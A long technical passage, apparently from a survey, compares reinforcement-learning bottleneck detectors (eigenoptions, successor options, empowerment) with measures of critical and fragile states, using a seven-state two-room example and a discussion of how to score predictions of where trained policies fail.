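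The same study gives some evidence about where option policies fail. When neural networks learned the options, the agent could no longer reliably detect when to stop, so the researchers ended each option after ten steps. In some states, the agent then walked into a wall or in a loop until the ten steps ran out. These policies otherwise behaved like the exact ones, so the failures probably occurred near the places where the exact options would have stopped. For the first eigenoptions, those places are usually corners. In another experiment, agents discovered their options during training. Most runs went well, but in a few, the agent came close to the goal and another option moved it away before it arrived. Both failures came from how the agent started and stopped its options, and neither required a doorway that was hard to get through.

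### Getting the bottlenecks back

The second eigenvector still contains the information that a bottleneck detector needs, and several methods use it differently from eigenoptions. Machado, Barreto and colleagues describe work by Stachenfeld and colleagues that puts states with positive entries in one group and states with negative entries in the other. This split approximates the best normalized cut, and the bottlenecks lie on the border between the groups. In the seven-state example, it separates the two rooms and leaves D, whose entry is 0, between them.

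Another way is to reward large changes in a feature's value. The 2017 Laplacian study discusses a method by Kompella and colleagues that learns slowly varying features of what the agent observes. Under certain conditions, these features match the Laplacian's eigenvectors. The method then trains skills that make the features vary a lot, and according to Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, such skills lead the agent to bottlenecks. This fits the example, where the second eigenvector changes three times as much on a step through the door as on a step from L1 to L3.

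#### Successor options

Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran (2019), in *Successor Options*, compare the rows of Ψ directly instead of using its eigenvectors. Two states in the same room have similar rows because an agent starting from either will visit much the same places. The method sorts the rows into a chosen number of clusters and, for each cluster, takes as a subgoal the state whose row points most nearly in the same direction as the cluster's center. It then trains an option for each subgoal that moves the agent toward it.

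Researchers disagree about what these subgoals are. Tomar and colleagues present them as landmarks in the middle of well-connected regions and as an alternative to bottlenecks. Machado, Barreto and colleagues conclude from that paper's maps that successor options find bottleneck states much more often than eigenoptions do, although nobody designed them to.

The seven-state example shows how both could be right. With two clusters, D's row is equally far from the two rooms and joins one of them arbitrarily. The subgoal is a far corner in the room without D and the state next to the door in the other room, because D pulls that cluster's center toward itself. With three clusters, D gets its own cluster and becomes a subgoal. The result therefore depends on the number of clusters, which the researcher chooses in advance. It also depends on the rooms being tiny, since a single doorway in a large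 building would seldom differ enough from its surroundings to get its own cluster.

#### Distances that misplace bottlenecks

Another approach treats a state's entries in several eigenvectors as coordinates and looks for states that are close to all the others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary distances between these coordinates can be misleading. In some of their mazes, a state clearly nearer to the goal than another had the larger coordinate distance to it. They correct this by dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue under the Laplacian K − W, which gives more weight to vectors that vary slowly across the whole building.

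When all the eigenvectors are included, the corrected distance between two states is proportional to the square root of their commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to get from one to the other and back. With all the eigenvectors but no correction, any two states are exactly √2 apart, so every state is equally central. In practice, researchers keep only the first few eigenvectors, so the uncorrected distances vary but may put the center in the wrong place.

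In the seven-state example, the average commute time to the other states is 23.1 steps from D, 25.8 from L3 or R1, and 32.9 from the corners. A score that favors short commutes would therefore pick D. Wang and colleagues used a similar centrality measure and located bottlenecks more accurately with their corrected distances than with the uncorrected ones. So even for a method designed to find bottlenecks, the scaling of the eigenvectors can determine whether it finds the right states.

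### Empowerment at openings in walls

The methods so far are based on how states connect. Empowerment instead measures how much an agent's choices can influence where it ends up. In the simplest case, every move works as intended and the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after those steps.

In the seven-state example, an agent starting at D can reach two states in one move, while an agent starting at L3 can reach three. In exactly two moves, an agent can reach five states from D (the four corners and D itself) but only four from L3 or a corner. D therefore has the highest empowerment for two moves, 2.3 bits compared with 2.0, but not for one.

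*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version. The agent chooses a skill, which is a policy it follows until a random stopping time. Empowerment is the most information that the choice of skill can carry about the state where the agent stops. A higher discount factor makes late stopping times more likely and so extends the horizon.

Ji and colleagues' main result about bottlenecks concerns an agent that returns to the same starting state after each attempt and keeps trying until an attempt ends in a given target state. The agent can pick a new skill at random for each attempt or stick to one. They prove that, with the best possible skills, the empowerment of the starting state equals the average difference between the logarithms of the expected numbers of attempts in the two cases. The average covers the skills and the states where they tend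 to lead. A state has high empowerment if sticking to the right skill saves many attempts. At a doorway, for example, an agent trying to reach the left room gains a lot from a skill that goes left.

To illustrate this, they computed empowerment in an 8 × 8 gridworld. Without walls, the center had the highest score. When they added walls with narrow openings and set γ to 0.95, the highest scores moved to the openings. With γ at 0.5, the door still scored high, but so did the middle of the space on each side of it. The eigenvectors of Ψ, by contrast, stay the same for every γ. The scores are lower bounds because the computation used a sample of possible skills. The paper's evidence for the effect at wall openings comes from this small grid.

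Of the measures in this section, empowerment comes closest to measuring whether the choice of action matters. But it is defined by the best possible set of skills, so it is the same whether or not a particular trained agent has learned them. It also falls when the agent has less control. If a slippery threshold sends the agent left or right at random whatever it tries, its choice of skill carries less information about where it will end up. The threshold then has lower empowerment, even though a tester would probably want to try it first.

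The measure also leaves out the task's reward. Ji and colleagues prove that in environments with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some benefit from choosing a skill after learning the reward, provided that rewards are drawn at random without favoring any states. They also construct cases where empowerment is arbitrarily high but the benefit is zero, because the reward varies only in ways that the skills don't affect. In the seven-state example, if entering L1 or R3 earned the same reward and ended the attempt, D would still connect the two rooms, but an agent there would do equally well going left or right.

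## States where the choice of action matters

To determine whether the choice of action matters in a state, methods for finding critical states compute the action value Q(s,a) of every available action and measure how far apart the values are. If the values are all equal, the agent can expect the same return whichever action it takes.

### Measuring the spread of action values

The simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst action:

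I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit this measure to Clouse and use it to decide when a trained agent should advise a beginner. In their experiments, the trained agent can suggest only a limited number of actions, so it saves its advice for states with a large gap. They reason that a single move can decide the game in some situations but makes little difference in others.

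Torrey and Taylor also describe a teacher that learns in advance which action the student intends to take. It gives advice only if the state is important and the intended action differs from the one the teacher would choose. The second condition separates fragile states from critical ones. The teacher can tell from its action values where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, but it needs to know the student's intended action to tell whether the student is about to make one.

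The gap between the best and worst action values ignores every other action. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* that the gap can be the same when the values are evenly spread and when all but one are close to the best. They proposed using the variance of the values instead. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average action value from the best one, which gives the expected loss from choosing an action at random.

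Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derive the variance from the idea that a critical choice settles much of what was uncertain about the outcome. Writing G for the return, they define the importance of a state as

SI(s) = Var[G | s] − Eₐ[Var[G | s, a]] = Varₐ[Q(s,a)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the return in state s. The second is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the action is known. The difference equals the variance of the action values. Karino and colleagues give every action the same weight, so with |A| actions and a mean value of Q̄(s), the formula becomes

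SI(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ (Q(s,a) − Q̄(s))²

Luck doesn't raise this score. A slippery threshold where the agent's choice has no effect has an SI of 0.

The next table shows the measures for the seven-state example, with γ = 0.9 and optimal play after the first action. It omits R3 because the attempt ends there.

| State | Steps lost by the worst move | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Variance |
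|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.0013 |
| L3 | 2 | 0.154 | **0.103** | 0.0053 |
| D | 2 | 0.171 | 0.086 | **0.0073** |
| R1 | 2 | **0.190** | 0.097 | 0.0060 |
| R2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different state first. R1 has the largest gap because it is next to the goal, where discounting has reduced the values least. L3 ranks first on the measure that uses the average because two of its three actions are bad, which pulls the average down. D has the largest variance because its actions are evenly split, with one good and one bad.

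These quirks also appear in larger tasks. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the gap to a small version of Pac-Man and finds that the important states are those where Pac-Man is right beside the food. Moving away instead of eating changes the return a lot, but the paper notes that one wouldn't expect to have to guide Pac-Man in these positions.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a different weakness of the variance. Suppose a state has 21 actions, one worth 100 and the other 20 worth −100. Every other action is worth 200 less than the good one, and the variance is about 1,814. If the values are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random action is worth only 100 less than the best on average, but the variance is about 3,667. So the variance can rank a state with a single safe action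 below one where many actions are nearly as good as the best, while a tester would want the opposite ranking.

### What the agent does after the action

The spread of values across actions depends only on the task if the agent acts optimally afterward, but it also depends on the policy's later mistakes if the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose a policy in the seven-state example acts optimally everywhere except at D, where it always turns back to L3. If the agent acts optimally after moving from R1 to D, the move adds two steps, and the gap at R1 is 0.19. If it follows this policy instead, it never leaves the left room again, so the move forfeits the whole reward and the gap rises to 1. Under this policy, every action at L3 has a value of 0, so the gap there disappears. The policy's error at D therefore makes R1 more critical and L3 not critical at all, even though the layout is the same.

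Grushin and colleagues use the policy's own play. Their "true criticality" is the expected drop in return when random actions replace the policy's actions for n steps:

c(t, n; π) = E[return under π] − E[return under π with random actions at steps t to t + n − 1]

For the policy above, the return from D is 0. If the agent instead takes one random action at D, it moves to R1 half the time and then reaches the goal, so the expected return is 0.45. The criticality of D is therefore −0.45, which makes D the least critical state by this measure, even though the policy always errs there.

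Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that a bad policy can make a critical situation score low. They still prefer their definition because the alternative requires an optimal policy, which may be impractical to find. While the agent is running, they use a faster proxy, such as the difference between the agent's estimates for its best and worst actions, which usually stays high even when the policy is bad. They use this proxy to estimate how many random actions the agent can tolerate. For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the lowest tolerance contained 47% of its losses. This is encouraging for oversight, but tolerance is likely to shrink just before a loss, when a tester may have little left to learn.

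Other papers are less clear about which assumption they make. Huang and colleagues write their action values as those of the policy, but their formula assumes that the agent takes the highest-valued action at every later step. Karino and colleagues define SI with the current policy, but in their maze they use Q-learning, which estimates the values under optimal play.

Using the agent's own estimates also assumes the agent has learned the task correctly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose policy doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical. A tester who relied on that policy's list of critical states would leave out red lights.

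#### Using the policy's uncertainty as a shortcut

Some methods use the entropy of the policy instead of action values. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if the entropy is low. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, instead picks out states where the entropy is high.

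Both choices make sense for the policies involved. Huang and colleagues train their policy to act as randomly as it can without losing reward, so it commits to an action only where the choice matters. *CARL* targets decisions where several actions seem plausible and the best one is hard to identify. High entropy there suggests that the policy may be about to make a mistake, which is closer to fragility than to criticality. This signal also misses any state where the policy is confidently wrong.

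*Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a definition for agents that use tools over several turns, and one of its three conditions has the same weakness. First, the best action must be better than the average action of a reference policy by some minimum amount, which the paper calls headroom. Second, the values of the actions that the current policy actually tries must vary. Third, a signal available within a few turns must capture the action's effect on the final reward. D fails the second condition under the policy that always turns back there, because that policy never tries anything else. The condition is reasonable for choosing where to train, since an agent that tries only one action has nothing to compare, but a tester would want to include D.

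### Moves that the agent can't undo

A move is reversible if the agent can return to the state it left. In the seven-state example, it can always do so in one step. If the agent acts optimally after a single wrong move, that move therefore adds at most two steps to its path, one to make the move and one to undo it. D, L3 and R1 each have a neighbor that is farther from the goal, so the worst move there adds two steps. At L1, L2 and R2, the worst move leads to a state that is just as far from the goal and adds one step.

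The two-step limit would hold even in a building with a thousand rooms, however many shortest paths ran through each doorway. The agent loses more only if it repeats its mistake. If a policy turns back at D with probability p on each visit and otherwise acts optimally, it loses 2p/(1 − p) steps on average, which is 2 steps when p is 0.5 and 18 when p is 0.9.

Irreversible moves are different because some lead to dead ends, where the agent can no longer succeed. Others are harmless, such as going through a door that locks behind the agent when it never needs to go back.

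*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does. The paper studies patients with sepsis in intensive care, where the actions are treatments. To find dead ends, it uses a reward of −1 for any move into a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The negative of an action's optimal value is then the lowest probability of failure that can follow it. A state is a dead end if every action in it has an optimal value of −1. These values measure only the risk of failure, so taking longer to reach the same outcome does not change them.

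Fatemi and colleagues note that the states beside dead ends may be the most important to warn about, since they may offer the last chance to avoid failure. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls them boundary states. Failure can still be avoided from a boundary state, but at least one of its actions has a positive probability of leading to a state where every policy is certain to fail. That probability can be very small, and the action may be one that no sensible policy would choose.

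Whether a state looks safe also depends on how the agent is assumed to act afterward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) judges a state's safety by what the safest policy could do from it. It shows that an earlier method, which judged states by the policy being trained for the task, can mistake safe states for dead ends in areas the agent has barely explored. In the seven-state example, judging by the policy that always turns back at D would make the entire left room look like a dead end.

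### The objection to bottleneck detectors and the cliff maze

Karino and colleagues argue that bottleneck detectors based on visit counts, graph clusters or successful runs can all pick states that aren't critical for success, because the agent can retrace its steps after a wrong move there. In the two-room building, for example, D has the highest betweenness, but the worst mistake there adds two steps, no more than at L3 or R1.

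To test their own measure, they built a maze of 121 cells. The agent starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right. Every cell in the center column is a cliff except the middle one, so the agent has to pass through that opening. Reaching the goal earns 1, falling off a cliff earns −1, and either ends the attempt. After 100,000 steps of exploration, the variance was highest at the opening.

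They then used the variance to guide learning. Their agent marked the 10% of states with the highest SI as critical, and in those states it took, 95% of the time, the best action it knew. It explored more elsewhere, so its overall share of random actions was about the same as an ordinary agent's. In 100 runs with each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450, and the mean fell from 26,789 to 8,468.

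The experiment shows that the variance can be used to find the opening and that knowing about the opening helps an agent learn. It doesn't show that the variance works better than a bottleneck detector, because the comparison was with ordinary exploration. A method that looked only for connections would probably choose the opening too, since it is the only connection between the two halves of the maze.

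The layout also shows why the variance is higher at the opening than at other dangerous cells. Ten cells on each side of the center column are next to a cliff, and one of the four moves from each of them is fatal. At the opening, two of the four moves are fatal. If discounting is weak, so that every fall lowers the return by about the same amount, the variance is about a third higher at the opening. The gap between the best and worst moves would hardly distinguish the opening from the other 20 cells. All 21 cells are boundary states, but only the opening is a bottleneck.

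Karino and colleagues' threshold is relative, so it marks a tenth of the states as critical even in a task where no choice matters much. They acknowledge that the method doesn't improve exploration in such tasks. The measure worked as intended on a harder problem, the Atari game Breakout. States scored high when the paddle had to move toward the falling ball, but no longer counted as critical once the agent was certain to hit it.

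### Moving the trap in the seven-state example

Adding a single trap to the two-room building separates the two properties. The trap is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. The table gives the unweighted betweenness of four states and the gap between the best and worst action in each under optimal play.

| State | No trap | One-way trap off L2 | One-way trap off D |
|---|---|---|---|
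| D | 18; 0.171 | 21; 0.171 | 24; 0.900 |
| L3 | 16; 0.154 | 20; 0.154 | 18; 0.154 |
| R1 | 16; 0.190 | 18; 0.190 | 18; 0.190 |
| L2 | 0; 0.073 | 6; 0.729 | 0; 0.073 |

When there is no trap, D has the highest betweenness, but every mistake does little harm. No state is critical if all that matters is whether the agent eventually reaches the goal.

**Trap off L2.** L2 is now the only state where a mistake can be fatal. Its gap is almost four times the next largest, and its variance, 0.107, is more than 14 times that of D. Betweenness still ranks L2 fourth, behind three states where a mistake adds two steps, so a tester who could start only from the top three states on that list would miss it.

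When the trap is off D, D has both the highest betweenness and the only fatal choice. A bottleneck detector correctly ranks D first, but it would do so without the trap too.

The position of the trap also affects how often an agent falls into it. Suppose a policy chooses the best move 90% of the time in every state and otherwise picks one of the wrong moves at random. Starting from L1, it falls into the trap off D in about 5.5% of attempts, but into the trap off L2 in only about 0.8%. Every trip to the goal passes through D, where one mistake is enough. To reach the trap off L2, the agent has to stray into L2, which isn't on the shortest path, and then make a second mistake. Structure therefore affects the total number of failures by changing how often the agent faces a dangerous choice. The gap and the variance don't measure this exposure, and neither structure nor action values show how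 often a real policy errs at D or L2.

### When bottlenecks are also critical

The two properties coincide when the moves that are hard or impossible to undo are concentrated at the states that connect regions. An agent in a narrow passage may be able to step back from any mistake, so the choice of action there may matter little, and a fatal move may be in a side room, which isn't a bottleneck. For the two rankings to agree, fatal moves must also be rare elsewhere. If every state in the building had a trap beside it, D would be critical but wouldn't stand out.

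A tester can check this condition on the graph if the graph records the direction of moves and includes the failures. When moves always work as intended, the tester starts at the goal, follows the edges backward and marks every state from which the agent can reach the goal. The unmarked states are dead ends, and any marked state with an edge into one of them is a boundary state. This identifies the fatal choices without a bottleneck detector. Betweenness can then help estimate which of those choices the agent will probably face most often.

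Some tasks satisfy most of the condition by design. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with many dead ends and rewards far from the start, a combination they call the bridge effect. A related patent application, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more exact definition. An environment has the effect if, for every N greater than 1, an agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random is less likely to reach a positive reward within N steps than to enter a dead end.

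In the application's example game, the agent must cross a straight bridge, and any step off it leads to a dead end. The agent may keep acting for a random length of time after such a step before the attempt ends, so it gets no immediate signal of which move was fatal. Ordinary methods could need millions of attempts to learn to cross. An agent that learned to avoid actions likely to lead to dead ends needed fewer than 3,000 attempts, even on a bridge 25 states long.

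Every state between the ends of the bridge is both a structural bottleneck and a critical state, since the agent has to pass through it and can fall from it. But the two measures rank these states differently. Betweenness is highest in the middle of the bridge, where the most trips between other states pass through. With a discounted reward at the far end, the gap in value between staying on and falling off is largest at the last state before the goal. If the only concern is whether the agent gets across, a fall is equally serious everywhere on the bridge, and neither score gives a tester a reason to prefer one state to another.

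## Where a particular policy errs, and how to score a prediction of it

A particular trained agent may fall from the same spot on a bridge nearly every time, even if a fall is equally serious everywhere on it. To find that spot, a tester has to examine the agent's own policy. Different ways of doing this can pick out different states, because a policy can be fragile in a state for different reasons.

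### Four forms of fragility

- **Errors in normal running:** the agent often chooses a wrong action when it reaches the state by itself.
- **Sensitivity to observations:** a small change in what the agent observes makes it choose a worse action.
- **Sensitivity to a forced action:** if something makes the agent take a wrong action once, its policy doesn't make up the loss.
- **Poor behavior in rarely trained states:** the agent acts badly when a tester places it in the state, but it seldom gets there by itself.

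The seven-state example with a one-way trap off D can show all four. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent always starts in L1. It moves correctly in L1, L3, D and R2. In R1, it goes to R2 instead of the goal one time in five. It never visits L2, but if a tester put it there, it would always step to L1 instead of L3. A slight blur in its camera image affects it only at L3, where it makes the agent turn back.

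| State | Wrong moves in normal running | Moves changed by blur | Return lost to one random action | Wrong moves when started there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | 0% | 100% | 0.12 | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| R1 | 20% | 0% | 0.08 | 20% |
| L2 | never visited | 0% | −0.04 | 100% |

A different state ranks first in each column. (The loss at L2 is negative because a random move there is better than the policy's move.) Betweenness ranks D first, which is correct for forced actions but wrong for the other three forms.

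Sensitivity to a forced action is close to criticality, but it also depends on how well the policy being tested recovers from that action. The agent in the table handles D perfectly, so a tester who only watched it run would never see it fail there.

### Evidence that the forms differ in practice

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity to forced actions in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. It scores each demonstrated state by how much the worst small change to the robot's action there would raise the risk of failure. In a hammering task, the score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle.

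A policy that stacks cubes made larger errors in the high-scoring states, and retraining it with more weight on those states raised its success rate from 68% to 91%. The same retraining left the success rate of a peg-insertion policy at about 25%, apparently because that policy was already accurate where accuracy mattered most. So whether a policy errs more in sensitive states differs from task to task.

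*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) reports a case that contradicts the idea that policies fail where decisions matter most. It ranks states by how much an agent's results suffer when it takes a default action, such as repeating its last move, instead of the one its policy chose. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a strong policy and a weak one agreed on 80% of the actions in the top tenth of states, and most of the difference between them lay in lower-ranked states. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents learn what to do in the most important states first. This was an initial comparison in one simple task, but the same reasoning could apply to doorways, since an agent that can't get through the doorway never earns the reward.

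A policy can also be sensitive to small changes where there is no bottleneck. *STACHE* (2025) examines an agent in an empty square room and counts the connected situations around a given state in which it keeps choosing the same action. Around one state, the agent kept moving forward in 16 situations. Around another, it did so in only 2, and almost any change of position or direction made it stop moving forward. A changed action isn't always an error, since an agent that has moved sideways may need to turn. The count therefore shows where to look for errors but doesn't measure how often they occur.

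Training can also change what a policy is sensitive to. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the small image changes that most quickly moved Atari-playing agents away from their preferred actions. Agents trained to resist such changes were still sensitive to some, but their sensitivities differed from those of ordinary agents and varied much more over time.

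#### States that the agent seldom saw in training

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) distinguishes states that an agent could reach but normally doesn't from valid states that it could never reach from its usual start. In the game Amidar, the player fills in line segments by walking along them. When the researchers filled in one segment before the start, the agent had slightly less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth. A transition graph built from ordinary play would not contain that starting state, so no bottleneck score could flag it.

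Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested simulated walking robots by having one agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. On a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a standard method, failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests. When they took over from other PPO agents, they failed from 81.6% of the states. Those states were recoverable, since the agents that had reached them rarely failed. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell while correcting another agent's. On a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, the failure rate after a takeover was 3.5%.

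Training the agents to withstand altered observations didn't reliably help. On states from PPO agents, the humanoid's failure rate fell from 81.6% to 63.2%, but a two-legged walker's rose from 70.1% to 75.1%.

### Timing a disturbance by the policy's preferences

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied when a small disturbance to the screen image does the most harm to an agent playing Atari games. They disturbed the image only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another, which they measured as

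c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. In Pong, the score is high when the ball is about to reach the paddle and low when it is far away. On average over five games, disturbing about 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as disturbing all of them.

The result shows that a policy's preferences can be used to choose moments when a disturbance does harm. But the comparison was with disturbing every step, not an equal number of randomly chosen steps, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from good timing.

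Timing by preference also differs from timing by position in the graph. For the agent in the table above, c is 0.8 in R1, the only state where the agent errs in normal running, and 1 in every other state. L2 scores 1, the maximum, because the agent would be certain there, although wrong. If retraining made the agent hesitate at D, c would fall at D, but D's betweenness would stay the same.

Grushin and colleagues used a version of this measure as their faster proxy for criticality. One of their Pong agents scored nearly the maximum, but its preferences seemed to understate the importance of some situations. So a policy can play well even when its preferences are a poor guide to where its choices matter.

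A later survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), separates changes to what the agent observes from changes to what happens in its environment. A self-driving car might misread the traffic, or it might read the traffic correctly but have its wheels turn at a slightly different angle from the one it chose. The survey also separates disturbances designed to change the agent's next decision from those designed to lower its total reward. The blur at L3 changes the decision every time but loses the agent only two steps if it lasts for one visit. A tester would rank L3 above D by counting changed decisions, but D above L3 by measuring the reward lost after a forced action.

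### Finding the decision that caused a failure

To call a state fragile because the agent fails there, a tester has to know which decision caused the failure. The failure may not become visible until much later.

Suppose attempts in the original seven-state building end after five moves, and an agent goes from L1 to L2, back to L1, and then through L3 and D to R1. It runs out of moves one step from the goal because it wasted two moves in the left room. A tester who recorded only where attempts end would blame R1, which is next to the doorway. Step limits can therefore make failures cluster around a bottleneck even if the agent makes no mistakes there.

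A counterfactual check looks for the cause directly:

1. Restore the exact situation before the suspect decision.
2. Replace the action that the agent took.
3. Let the same policy continue until the attempt ends.
4. Repeat this several times, and compare the success rate with that of reruns that keep the original action.

The last step matters when the policy or the environment is random, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without any correction.

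Even with this check, the answer depends on the definition of a cause. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the cause as the earliest step at which one corrected action would turn the failure into a success. In the example, that is the first move, from L1 to L2, so the failure is placed at L1. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a robot arm at laboratory benches, uses the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. The agent could still have reached the goal in time from L2, so this definition picks the move from L2 back to L1 and places the failure at L2.

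The correct action may also be unknown. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing the return from the chosen action with the average return from random actions at the same step, much as Grushin and colleagues do to measure criticality. The comparison indicates an error only when the chosen action's return is below that average.

Restoring the situation exactly can be difficult. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from a robot policy's natural failures, saves the simulator's state and the scene layout, and also reconstructs the gripper controller's state from earlier actions. Without reruns, researchers need a rule of thumb for when a failure began. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses whichever came first: the last time the hand lost its grip on the object, or the time by which nine in ten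 successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. This is more precise than using the end of the attempt, but an earlier decision may still have caused the failure.

Some failures have no single cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of language-model agents that fix software bugs, restarted the agents from many points in each run, and estimated the probability of success from each point. Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop in this probability came a median of 28% of the way through. A median of 6 steps later, the agent reached the point after which it had almost no chance of success. The visible symptom, such as an error message, could appear even later. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the lost probability.

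The check also required many restarts, an average of 331 per failed run. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the curves they had measured, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A list of "true" fragile states is therefore an estimate, and some of a predictor's apparent misses may be errors in the list.

### Scoring a list of predicted states

Suppose a tester has settled on one form of fragility and measured it in every state. A predictor, such as a bottleneck detector, has flagged some of the states in advance. A hit is a flagged state that turns out to be fragile. Four numbers describe the result:

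- **Precision** is the number of hits divided by the number of flagged states.
- **Recall** is the number of hits divided by the number of fragile states.
- **The base rate** is the number of fragile states divided by the number of all states.
- **Lift** is precision divided by the base rate.

Suppose a task has 100 states, 5 of them fragile, and the predictor flags 10 states, 2 of them fragile. Its precision is 2/10 = 0.2 and its recall is 2/5 = 0.4. The base rate is 5/100 = 0.05, so the lift is 0.2/0.05 = 4. A tester who checks the flagged states finds fragile ones at four times the rate of a tester who picks states at random, but eight of the ten flags are false alarms and the predictor misses three fragile states.

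Accuracy, the share of states classified correctly, would be misleading here. This predictor classifies 89 of the 100 states correctly, while a useless one that flagged nothing would get 95 right.

The lift of 4 also rests on only two hits, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ten states picked at random would include at least two of the five fragile ones about 7.7% of the time. To rule out luck, a study needs more fragile states, usually from several environments and several separately trained policies.

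Lift also equals recall divided by the share of states flagged, which here is 0.4/0.1 = 4. The same calculation gives a lift of 9.4 for the Beamrider agent, which had 47% of its losses in 5% of moments. The two lifts aren't directly comparable, because one is based on states and the other on moments in a game. The base rate also limits lift, so if half of all states are fragile, even a perfect predictor can't have a lift above 2.

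A predictor that flags one obvious state and misses the rest could score well on precision alone. Grushin and colleagues similarly criticize earlier tests of criticality measures, which penalized false alarms but tended to ignore critical moments that the measures missed.

Predicting a fragile state is more useful to a tester if that state causes many failures. If a list includes two of the five fragile states, and those two cause 80 of every 100 failures, its recall is 0.4 for states but 0.8 for failures. A study should report both, because recall for failures depends heavily on how often the agent visits each state.

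### What a bottleneck score has to beat

A lift above 1 shows only that the flags are better than random. Bottlenecks differ from other states in several ways, and a simpler property might explain the result. A fair comparison needs at least four controls.

**Visit frequency.** An agent that errs at the same rate on every visit will make the most errors in the states it visits most, and many of these are bottlenecks. The comparison should therefore use errors per visit as well as total errors. Pouget and colleagues show how a frequency ranking can look better than it is. They let an agent use its trained policy only in the top-ranked states and a default action elsewhere. Ranking by frequency seemed to work well when they counted the states where the agent still used the policy. It did much worse when they counted steps, because the agent spent most of its time in those states.

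Discounting, step limits and the order in which an agent learns can make errors more common at certain distances from the goal, so a doorway should be compared with ordinary states at about the same distance.

**The action-value gap.** If the gap between the values of the best and worst actions identifies the same states, the graph adds nothing for a tester who already has the action values. Ciftci and colleagues compared their score with two measures based on action values, with distance to the object, and with the size of the robot's movements. They adjusted the measures so that each concentrated on particular states to the same degree. Policies retrained with their score succeeded in 61.5% of trials on average, compared with 49.2% for the best alternative. The experiment tested how useful the measures are for training, not how well they predict errors, but a comparison of predictors should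 likewise have each one flag the same number of states.

An agent's own estimate of its future return may help predict where it will fail. In the takeover tests by Lan and colleagues, humanoid agents trained with a method called SAC took over in states from other SAC agents' runs. Their estimates averaged 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 in states where they succeeded. Reading such an estimate, or the entropy of the policy, takes much less computation than building a transition graph.

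Suppose the ten most visited states in the 100-state case also include two fragile ones, so visit frequency has a lift of 4 too. If they are the same two states that the bottleneck score flagged, the score adds nothing to a simple visit count, but if they are different, the two lists together contain four of the five fragile states. To test whether the bottleneck score adds information, an evaluator can compare bottlenecks with other states that match them on all four controls, using runs that played no part in building the graph or choosing the flags.

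## The argument from bottleneck to failure, premise by premise

The case for testing a policy at bottlenecks rests on four premises:

1. Bottleneck detectors find states that many routes share.
2. A trained policy therefore passes through those states often.
3. Errors there cost more than errors elsewhere.
4. The policy is at least as likely to err there as elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, failures concentrate at bottlenecks, and a tester who can run only a few trials should start there. To check the argument, we need to know how visits to a state, errors there and the consequences of those errors combine. Reinforcement learning has an exact formula for this.

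### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lemma that compares the returns of any two policies. Here, the two are a trained policy and optimal play. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s under optimal play, and Q*(s,a) the expected return if the agent takes action a first and plays optimally afterward. Taking action a in state s then loses V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is zero for the best action. The trained policy's shortfall from optimal play is the expected discounted sum of these losses over an attempt.

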